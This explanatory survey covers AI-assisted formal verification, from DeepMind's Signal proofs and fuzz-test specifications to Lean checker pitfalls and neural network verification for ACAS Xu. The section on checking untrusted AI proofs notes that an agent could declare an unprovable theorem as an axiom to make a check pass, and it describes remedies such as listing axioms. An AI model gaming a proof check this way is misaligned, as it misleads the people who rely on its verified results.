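DeepMind's team used two standard ways of modelling an attacker. In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker may be any program that runs in a reasonable time. The proof shows that anyone who can break the protocol can also break one of the cryptographic components it uses. Suppose an attacker breaks one of n sessions with probability ε. Typically, one can turn this into an attack on a component by guessing which session will be broken, and that attack succeeds with probability at least ε/n. If nobody can break the component with probability greater than δ, then ε is at most nδ. With a billion sessions (about 2^30) and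 δ = 2^−100, the attacker's chance is at most about 2^−70.

The bound's usefulness depends on the assumption about δ, which nobody has proved for the ciphers and key exchanges in use. DeepMind's computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with conventional computers.

A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect. The attacker can read, block and forge messages, but needs the key to decrypt encrypted ones. This leaves out attacks on the ciphers themselves and makes it easier to find flaws in how the protocol combines them. Researchers can model a quantum computer by giving the attacker an extra power, such as working out a conventional private key from the public one. DeepMind's symbolic proof shows that the handshake's secret stays safe from a future quantum attacker. It does not prove the other guarantees against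 that attacker, and Libnanews notes that how the two parties authenticate each other in PQXDH still depends on a conventional assumption.

The proof relies on contracts, which describe what each low-level cryptographic component is supposed to do, and on assumptions about the components' security. The proof could therefore miss an error in a component's code. Other projects verify this kind of code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) used Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean, to verify components including SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a post-quantum key exchange. Microsoft has also used Aeneas on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library.

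### Two restored bugs and 26,000 trusted lines

The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. This could mean that the code was already sound or that the specifications were too weak to rule anything out. To find out which, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem.

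This test is sensible because a specification should rule out programs known to be wrong. But it used only two bugs, both of which the team knew in advance, and the results apply more to the symbolic specifications than to the computational ones.

The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of security specifications and machine descriptions that users have to trust. These are far more manageable to read than the proof, which is 250 times as long, but they are still three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. Ganglani (2026) notes in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that anyone can check that the proof is valid with Lean's kernel instead of trusting DeepMind. To conclude anything about Signal, that person also has to trust the 26,000 lines, the assumptions about the cryptographic components, and the processor.

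Some press reports claimed more than this. Tom's Hardware called it a "complete formal proof" of the code behind Signal's encryption, but added that such a proof probably would not catch malicious code in the app that copied people's messages. Ganglani stresses that DeepMind did not check the whole app. Messages can also leak through the phone's keyboard, its backups or the recipient.

### Fuzz tests as specifications

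DeepMind's experts could base their specifications on a well-studied protocol, but most software has no equivalent. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up that works on program verification, used fuzz tests as a substitute, which many software libraries already have.

A fuzz test runs a library's function on random or mutated inputs, often for days, and reports any input that makes the function crash. The test's code already specifies how to call the function and what counts as a failure, so it can be turned into a specification by requiring that the function never fail on any input. For example, a fuzz test of an image decoder might try ten million files and check whether the decoder ever reads outside its memory. The theorem would be that no file of the permitted size makes it do so.

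Anthropic and Theorem applied this approach to code compiled for RISC-V processors. Their proofs rely on a mathematical model of Linux and cover single-threaded programs that are statically linked, meaning that all the library code is in one file. A phone app usually runs many threads and loads libraries while running, so a proof about the library would not automatically apply to the app. The specification also defines failure the same way the fuzz test does, so if the test checks only for crashes, a decoder that turned every picture upside down would pass.

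*SafeJIT* (2026) openly states a similar limit. It proves that a just-in-time compiler, or JIT, is safe but not that it is correct, so an engine that computed 2 + 2 as 5 without touching forbidden memory could satisfy the theorem. A JIT translates a program into machine code while the program runs. It often guesses from what it has seen so far, for example that a variable will always hold a number, and a wrong guess can be dangerous if the machine code does not allow for it. The proof first shows that a model of the JIT in Lean emits safe code for every well-formed function and every possible record of past behaviour. It then shows that the real JIT writes exactly the same code as the model.

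AI agents wrote the engine and its proofs, about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean. That is about 75 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. *SafeJIT* concedes that the higher ratio would be prohibitive for people. The work also exposed mistakes that tests could easily miss. For example, the engine did not check whether it had successfully flushed the processor's instruction cache. If a flush fails, the processor may run old instructions instead of new ones.

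### How a checker can accept a proof from an untrusted AI

A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so if a model's proof uses a misstated or invented theorem, its kernel rejects the line that uses it.

The same idea works for the solvers that many verification tools rely on, which are large programs and can be wrong, as the bug in cvc5 showed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) requires each answer to come with a certificate, a record detailed enough for a much smaller program to check. AI agents wrote the checkers and proved them correct, in about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 of verified Rust. People review about 2,500 lines of Isabelle specifications and a similar amount that mirrors them for the Rust version. The design doesn't assume that the certificates or the agents' own tests and reports are correct, but it still relies on Isabelle's kernel, several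 parsers and other supporting software.

A proof can pass Lean's kernel without establishing what its reader thinks it does. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, which is useful for mathematicians who want to explore what follows from it. An agent that cannot prove a theorem could declare the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept this proof because the theorem does follow from the axiom.

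Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so the remedy is to reject any theorem that needs more than the standard three. Under the first, statements that imply each other are equal. The second lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty type, and the third lets related objects count as equal. *Whiel* (2026), a tool for proving properties that relate runs of programs, rejects other axioms automatically. Like Isabelle, Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. Lean treats the placeholder as a special axiom, so the list also shows when a proof is incomplete.

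A Lean file can also change the notation and definitions its theorem uses, so the theorem may look right but mean something else. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a script that compares submitted code and proofs with a specification and guards against files that manipulate Lean's environment.

Some proofs need more computation than Lean's kernel can handle. Lean's native_decide command runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without a kernel check, so the proof also depends on the compiler and other software being correct. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used this command for a result about the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 3×3 matrices when every entry is 0 or 1. The computation took about 478,000 processor-hours.

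That project also exposed a flaw in the procedure. Lean finds the compiled code by its name and does not check that the code comes from the current definitions. The researchers got Lean to accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows, by using a toy program compiled from an older definition. To guard their actual result, they selected 744 computations, about 1 percent of the total, to repeat with a slower method that avoids the compiled library. They completed 382, mostly the smaller ones. These checks make an accidental mismatch less likely, but the result still depends on Lean's compiler.

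Running several independent checkers guards against kernel faults like the one in July 2026, but no number of checkers can show whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

### Whether the theorem means what people think it means

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. It says that every number at which the function is zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

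A small mistake in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could make a proof of it worthless. Textbooks often introduce the zeta function through a sum that makes sense only for numbers with a real part above 1. The function has no zeros there, so a theorem stated for those numbers alone would be true and easy to prove, and every checker would accept the proof. Hindustan Times reports that the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, declared "full confidence" in the proof after running Lean's checker. The check would be little evidence for the hypothesis if experts had not also vetted the statement, which required them to understand the zeta function but not to read the 17 million lines.

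On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proofs about quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles, including a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of a famous prize problem. Physicists who had taken on explaining and assessing the work later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's theorem was not the one the prize problem asks for. The problem's official description excludes a certain weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results about the theory. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind and calls the company's claim "extremely misleading".

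Woit complains that major magazines reported the result as a triumph. This is one person's view, but his objection does not depend on any error in the Lean proof. He is comparing the theorem with the press release, which proof checkers do not do.

Comparing thousands of theorems with their intended meanings is a large job, and some authors have begun to give it to AI as well. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) comes with a Lean package of 4,502 claims, all of which rest on the three standard axioms. A separate check confirmed that the proofs of 3,653 theorems match statements in another file. An AI review judged whether the Lean statements match the mathematical text. The author is open about this, but readers still have to trust a language model for that step.

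### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Many people who work with AI-written proofs say the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Tom's Hardware quotes DeepMind's paper as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and the team spent most of its effort on specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) also argues that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company with a commercial interest in such work.

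Proofs have become cheaper. In the Aeneas project, agents produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated few dollars per line of Rust. The $6 million for seL4 works out to nearly $700 per line of C. The programs and properties differ, and the newer estimate may leave out much of the staff's time, but these differences probably don't explain a roughly hundredfold gap. A talk by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit behind Lean, describes a smaller speed-up. With AI help, a proof about the borrow checker of the Move language, which stops programs from misusing references to data, took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

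For some of these projects, it was fairly clear from the start what to prove. SHA-3 and ML-KEM have published standards. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents ported Leroy's verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, with his theorem and proof as a guide. Most application software has neither a standard nor an earlier proof.

"Specification" can mean either the final statement to be proved, such as "an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages", or the invariants and other intermediate statements that the proof needs. If an agent writes a wrong invariant, the proof usually fails, so the agent loses time but does no harm. A proof of a wrong final statement may succeed, however, and the checker will not expose the mistake.

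The intermediate statements can take a lot of work. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language in which programmers attach contracts to their code. A tool called GNATprove turns the contracts and the language's rules into small claims to prove, such as that i lies within an array when a program reads element i. It proved 49,280 of these claims. *The Prover Is the Judge* explains that much of the labour in such projects goes into writing contracts and invariants, choosing data representations that suit the prover, and working out why a proof attempt failed.

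The figure of 49,280 excludes any requirement that nobody thought to specify. If no contract requires a program to erase a key after use, GNATprove does not check whether it does and reports no failure. The project also ran 1,600 tests, which can sometimes reveal such an omission because they show what the program does when it runs.

Invariants also help without a formal checker. Anthropic built a benchmark of logic bugs, in which a program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. AI models that looked for these bugs by writing informal proofs of correctness found far more when given the program's invariants. This makes sense because code that can refund an order twice, for example, is faulty only if each order allows one refund, and the people who run the shop can state that rule more reliably than a model can infer it.

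*SafeJIT* is a partial counterexample to the view that specification is the bottleneck. Most of the effort went into proofs about the JIT as a compiler. Safety is a fairly standard property, but it was hard to prove for a program that writes other programs. Specification seems to be the main difficulty for a protocol like Signal's, or for business software whose rules exist mostly in people's heads, and less so for compilers and standard algorithms.

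Agents can write the final specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system at GitHub that researches a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems with almost no human labour. On three real projects, it produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. But according to Xataka, Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that he does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be sitting exams it had written itself.

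Syme's approach works well for finding bugs, because an engineer can confirm a reported bug by running the program, even if the specification that led to it is poor. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a similar case in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but argue that it does not establish whether the code is correct. Someone who understands the software has to vouch for the specification to establish that, which is Chaudhuri's point.

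In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to automated proof altogether. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued against program verification on the grounds that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They now apply this argument to 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. They call specification, regress and utility the fatal weaknesses of automated proof. Regress is the worry that every checker needs its own checker. Independent checkers reduce this risk but do not remove it.

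DeMillo and Lipton's argument is strongest for mathematics, where people want to understand why a theorem is true. Signal users only need their messages to stay private, and gain little from an elegant proof. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that human attention is scarce, and reviewing the 26,000 lines beneath the Signal proof takes a lot of it. DeepMind has released them for others to examine. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO have a separate project, Signal Shot, to verify the protocol and its Rust code in Lean. If different people write its specifications, any disagreement with DeepMind's would be worth investigating.

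## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a small neural network

Engineers write an operating-system kernel line by line, but they train a neural network instead of writing its rules. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the network is a fixed program of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so people can try to prove properties of it. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

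ACAS Xu's developers first stored the best advice for a large grid of situations in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit in certified aircraft electronics. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that such tests could not rule out faults in a network that accepts a continuous range of inputs, so they tried to prove properties of a prototype instead.

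### What the networks compute

Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second

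Two other quantities determine which network the system uses. They are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each combination has its own network, so there are 5 × 9 = 45 networks.

A network outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

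Six layers, with 300 units in total, connect the inputs to the scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant to get z, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and passes on z; otherwise it is inactive and passes on zero.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. They defined the situation with these inequalities, in which angles are in radians:

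- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- v_own ≥ 980
- v_int ≥ 960

A heading of π (about 3.14) is directly opposite the aircraft's own, so ψ ≥ 3.10 describes an intruder flying almost straight at it.

The verification problem is to decide whether any input in an allowed set produces an unsafe output. For property 3, the allowed inputs are those that satisfy the five inequalities. An output is unsafe if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. A verifier disproves the property by finding a counterexample, which is an allowed input with an unsafe output, and proves it by showing that none exists.

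Many other properties fit the same form. For example, local robustness at an input x₀ means that the network makes the same decision for every input within a set distance of x₀. Those inputs are the allowed inputs, and the unsafe outputs are those that lead to a different decision.

### Intervals, lines and splits

The ReLUs make the problem hard. If we fix which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can quickly check against linear inequalities. But each ReLU can be active or inactive, so each one doubles the number of cases. With 300 ReLUs there are 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one.

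A tiny network shows how verifiers avoid most of these cases. It has one input x, between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 0.6. The simplest method is the interval arithmetic described earlier for ordinary programs. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5, as does the second. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 1, which does not prove that y ≤ 0.6. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic does not account for how the two ReLUs depend on the same x, which prevents both from being large at once.

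Splitting on the sign of x − 0.5 recovers this fact. If x is at least 0.5, the second ReLU is zero and the first is x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If x is below 0.5, the first ReLU is zero and the second is at most 0.5. These cases cover every x, so the true maximum is 0.5.

A better approximation can sometimes make the split unnecessary. Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

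ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, this means the first ReLU is at most 0.5x and the second is at most 0.5 − 0.5x. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so y ≤ 0.5.

Lines are not always enough. Let x run from −1 to 1 and consider

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The true maximum is again 0.5, at x = 0.5. But at that point the upper line for the first ReLU is at 0.75, while the second ReLU may be zero. The relaxation therefore allows y to reach 0.75, and the verifier cannot prove that y ≤ 0.6. It has to split on the sign of x. If x is negative, both ReLUs are zero and so is y. Otherwise, the first ReLU is exactly x. A ReLU is never below half its input, so the second is at least 0.5(x − 0.5), which gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

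The leading verifiers combine these two steps in a method called branch and bound:

1. Use a relaxation to calculate the smallest margin by which the output could satisfy the property.
2. If the margin is positive, the property holds in this case and needs no further work.
3. If it is negative, choose a ReLU whose state is still unknown and split the case in two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
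4. Repeat for each new case. The property is proved when no cases remain.

If the margin is still negative after the verifier has fixed every ReLU, the property is false, because nothing is left to approximate. Verifiers usually stop much earlier, since fixing one ReLU tightens the bounds on others.

The competition winner described below, α,β-CROWN, also tunes the slopes of the lower lines, as the example did by choosing a slope of one half. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut average verification time by 17 to 30 percent on five image networks by fixing several ReLUs at once and going back only if the verifier had gone too far. This works because the margin nearly always grows as the verifier splits a case further.

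### Why the problem is NP-complete

No known method avoids the doubling for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems. Researchers have found no such method in decades of trying, and most believe that none exists.

The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, someone has to choose true or false for several variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network can compute "not a" as 1 − a, and "a or b or c" as

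1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when all the clauses hold. The network can therefore output n if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

The network's inputs, however, can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so an input of 0.5 could produce a "solution" that is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added a small network to exclude such values, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that it let every value between 0 and 1 through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with what is essentially the first tiny network above. Its output is 0.5 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring an output of 0.5 forces each input to be true or false.

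Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the argument, which has to show that someone can check a proposed solution quickly. Katz and colleagues had used the input as the solution, without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, which leaves only a linear problem to solve. The verification problem is therefore tractable for networks with a small, fixed number of ReLUs.

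Katz and colleagues reached the right conclusion, but their written proof was wrong. They repaired the part about true and false values in a later version. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the difficulty arises even in networks with one hidden layer and one output. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a network trained to avoid aircraft may be easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

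### Reluplex and the ten properties

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be mismatched while it searches for a counterexample. It then fixes the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after fixing it five times. Splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs was often enough, because the bounds on the variables then determined which case applied to each of the others.

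Reluplex worked much better than general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the networks. With four hours for each problem, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, two other SMT solvers solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The ten properties were harder. These are five of the results:

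| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never has the best score | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
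| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The failures of properties 2 and 8 led to opposite conclusions. For property 2, Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away, which the property was too strict to allow. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex found a counterexample in both cases, but people had to decide whether the network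 or the specification was wrong.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary input points for one network. At one point, Reluplex found that changing each input value by at most 0.05 could alter the advisory, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. Proofs covering larger changes took much longer. At another point, proving robustness took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

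### What verifiers could prove in 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tools' progress since then. Eight teams entered, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. Teams earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

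The ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 problems, because the organisers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186, including property 7, which Reluplex had failed to solve. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. Faster computers explain part of the gain, but one of the three tools, nnenum, used no graphics processor, so better methods must explain much of it.

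ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did as follows on a selection of the regular ones:

| Benchmark | Weights and constants per network | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Collins Aerospace: remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| cGAN: generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
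| CORA: small images | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100: small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how many of its inputs can change. The largest network in the cGAN benchmark is about 18 times as large as the largest in CIFAR-100, but a verifier has to consider changes in only five input numbers and can split their ranges into smaller pieces. In a CIFAR-100 photograph, thousands of colour values can change at once.

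The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark and left out images that a simpler method could already verify, so the 64.5 percent result is lower than it would be on a random sample. The same team proposed several other benchmarks, which may have suited its own tool.

The largest network in either track had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a modern large language model has. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, appeared only in reduced form. The image transformer benchmark used two networks, each with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

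### Wrong answers from verifiers

The competition's organisers usually did not know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagreed, the organisers ran the network on the counterexample to check whether it broke the property. A false proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

One of the benchmarks with known answers encoded 100 logic puzzles as networks, half with a solution and half without, using a construction inspired by the one in *Reluplex*. Three tools answered all 100 correctly. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then refines the most extreme results, gave 33 incorrect answers. Its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox is a sophisticated form of testing and can easily miss a rare solution.

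Across the regular track, SobolBox gave 55 incorrect answers, NeuralSAT 5, CORA 2 and the other four tools none. These counts include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. The organisers then recounted, accepting counterexamples that came within one millionth of breaking the property. SobolBox's total rose to 437, CORA's to 20, NeuralSAT's to 17, NNV's from 0 to 19 and PyRAT's from 0 to 2. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule.

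The second count may be too harsh, because an input that almost breaks a property does not refute a proof of it. But the first was too lenient. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the organisers credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 problems had both a proof and a counterexample, yet neither tool lost points. These contradictions may have arisen because NNV's developers had added a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

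### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The organisers introduced the tolerance because rounding could make the same counterexample break a property on one computer and not on another. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, in a format called floating point. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results.

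Rounding affects the proof in two ways. The network on the aircraft may not compute exactly the function that the verifier analysed, much as Bentley's binary search ran on fixed-width integers while his proof assumed unbounded ones. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, so it might reject a real counterexample. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. Their results for property 3 were therefore very strong evidence rather than theorems.

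Engineers can deal with the first problem by proving a stronger property than they need. If "clear of conflict" always scores at least 0.01 above the best advisory, and rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, rounding cannot make "clear of conflict" the best advisory. For the second problem, a verifier can round every bound in the safe direction, as tools such as PyRAT do with the aim of staying sound.

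A verifier could also produce a proof for a small independent program to check, as Lean's tactics do. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and Kaulen and colleagues still describe it as a long-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers do this, users have to trust the whole tool, which may include a commercial optimiser and graphics software.

### One decision and a whole flight

Property 3 concerns a single output, but an aircraft receives a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. Suppose a network advises turning left, then right, then left again. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies property 3 every time, but the aircraft flies almost straight ahead into the intruder. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

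To prove that, a verifier has to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together, as a closed loop. It starts with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds, and computes every advisory the network could give. It then uses a model of flight to compute where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats this from the new set. The flight is safe if none of the sets includes a collision.

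Each set has to contain every possible state, so the tool makes it slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If every step made the set an extra 10 percent too wide, it would be almost seven times too wide after 20 steps, and the tool would probably raise a false alarm. ACAS Xu is also harder to analyze because each advisory determines which network the system uses next. Ten decisions in a row allow up to 5^10, or nearly 10 million, sequences of advisories, although most would not occur in a given encounter.

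A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with neural networks as controllers. The results depend on the model of the physical system as well as on the network. In the 2025 edition, one tool represented the problem differently from the others and got different results on two benchmarks, a pendulum and a system that controls a vehicle's orientation.

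Another approach uses a set of safe states that the system can never leave once it is inside, which is the same idea as the loop invariant in binary search. Engineers then have to check only a single step instead of a whole flight. The cersyve benchmark in the 2025 competition tests this property on nine control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. However, someone first has to find a suitable set, and the proof still depends on the model of the physics. In a related drone benchmark, that model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion.

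### What the properties leave out

The ten properties cover little of what people want from a collision-avoidance system. Property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of the full range of inputs, measured by volume. Volume is a crude measure, since a small region can contain the most dangerous encounters, but even in this region the property requires very little. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they have less than a second left. A strong turn would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same height, the advisory comes too late to help much. Property 3 is a useful check that the network has learned something sensible, but it does not show that aircraft will miss each other.

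The inequalities also don't exactly match the verbal description. Angles run from −π to π, so headings of 3.12 and −3.12 radians are both about 0.02 radians from directly opposite, one on each side. Property 3 covers the first but not the second, so the theorem excludes some intruders that anyone would describe as approaching head-on.

ACAS Xu is still easier to specify than most networks, because its inputs have physical meanings and its outputs can be compared with the original table. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it would be extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. This is why so many proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which does not require the original answer to be right, so even a network that calls every picture a cat is perfectly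 robust.

Engineers sometimes add a second network so that they can state properties of a controller that takes images as input. In one benchmark, the controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The second network generates these images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so properties can be stated in terms of where the aircraft is instead of the colours of pixels. Six tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply to a wet runway or a dirty lens unless the generator has learned to reproduce those conditions.

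All these theorems also take the inputs as given. If a sensor reports 5,000 feet when the intruder is 1,600 feet away, the network's input does not satisfy the inequalities of property 3, so the theorem does not apply.

### What aviation regulators accept

Proving ten properties of a neural network is not enough to get it approved, because regulators certify a product and look at how the developer built it as well as how it behaves. For conventional aircraft software, the American and European regulators accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show compliance. It requires developers to trace the code and tests back to written requirements and to show that the tests exercise the code thoroughly. A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proofs replace some of the tests and reviews.

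These rules do not suit neural networks well. One test can run nearly every line of a network's code, because the program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. The network's learned behavior is in its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "turn right if the intruder approaches from the left".

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, therefore uses learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, the agency asks developers for evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model, including how well the model performs on new data and how stable its outputs are when the inputs change slightly. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and models that stop learning before they enter service, but not fully autonomous systems. In a roadmap published the same year, the US Federal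 Aviation Administration also treats models with fixed weights separately from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with low-risk applications.

Formal verification can supply part of this evidence. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using it for learning assurance. Collins describes checking correctness and robustness as crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions. The company also contributed the competition benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. The benchmark's properties include robustness to changes of 5 to 40 percent in a few sensor readings, and monotonicity, which means, for example, that the predicted life should not rise when the signs of wear increase.

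Six tools solved all 62 of the Collins problems, proving 39 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 23. A manufacturer seeking approval would have to address each of those 23 by retraining the network, restricting when the aircraft may use it, or persuading the regulator that the property was stricter than safety required.

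## Large language models: what can and cannot be proved about them

A language model is a neural network, so the verification problem is the same as for ACAS Xu: choose a set of allowed inputs and prove that none of them produces an unsafe output. Researchers have done this for language models, but only for tiny models, tiny changes to a prompt, or one prompt at a time.

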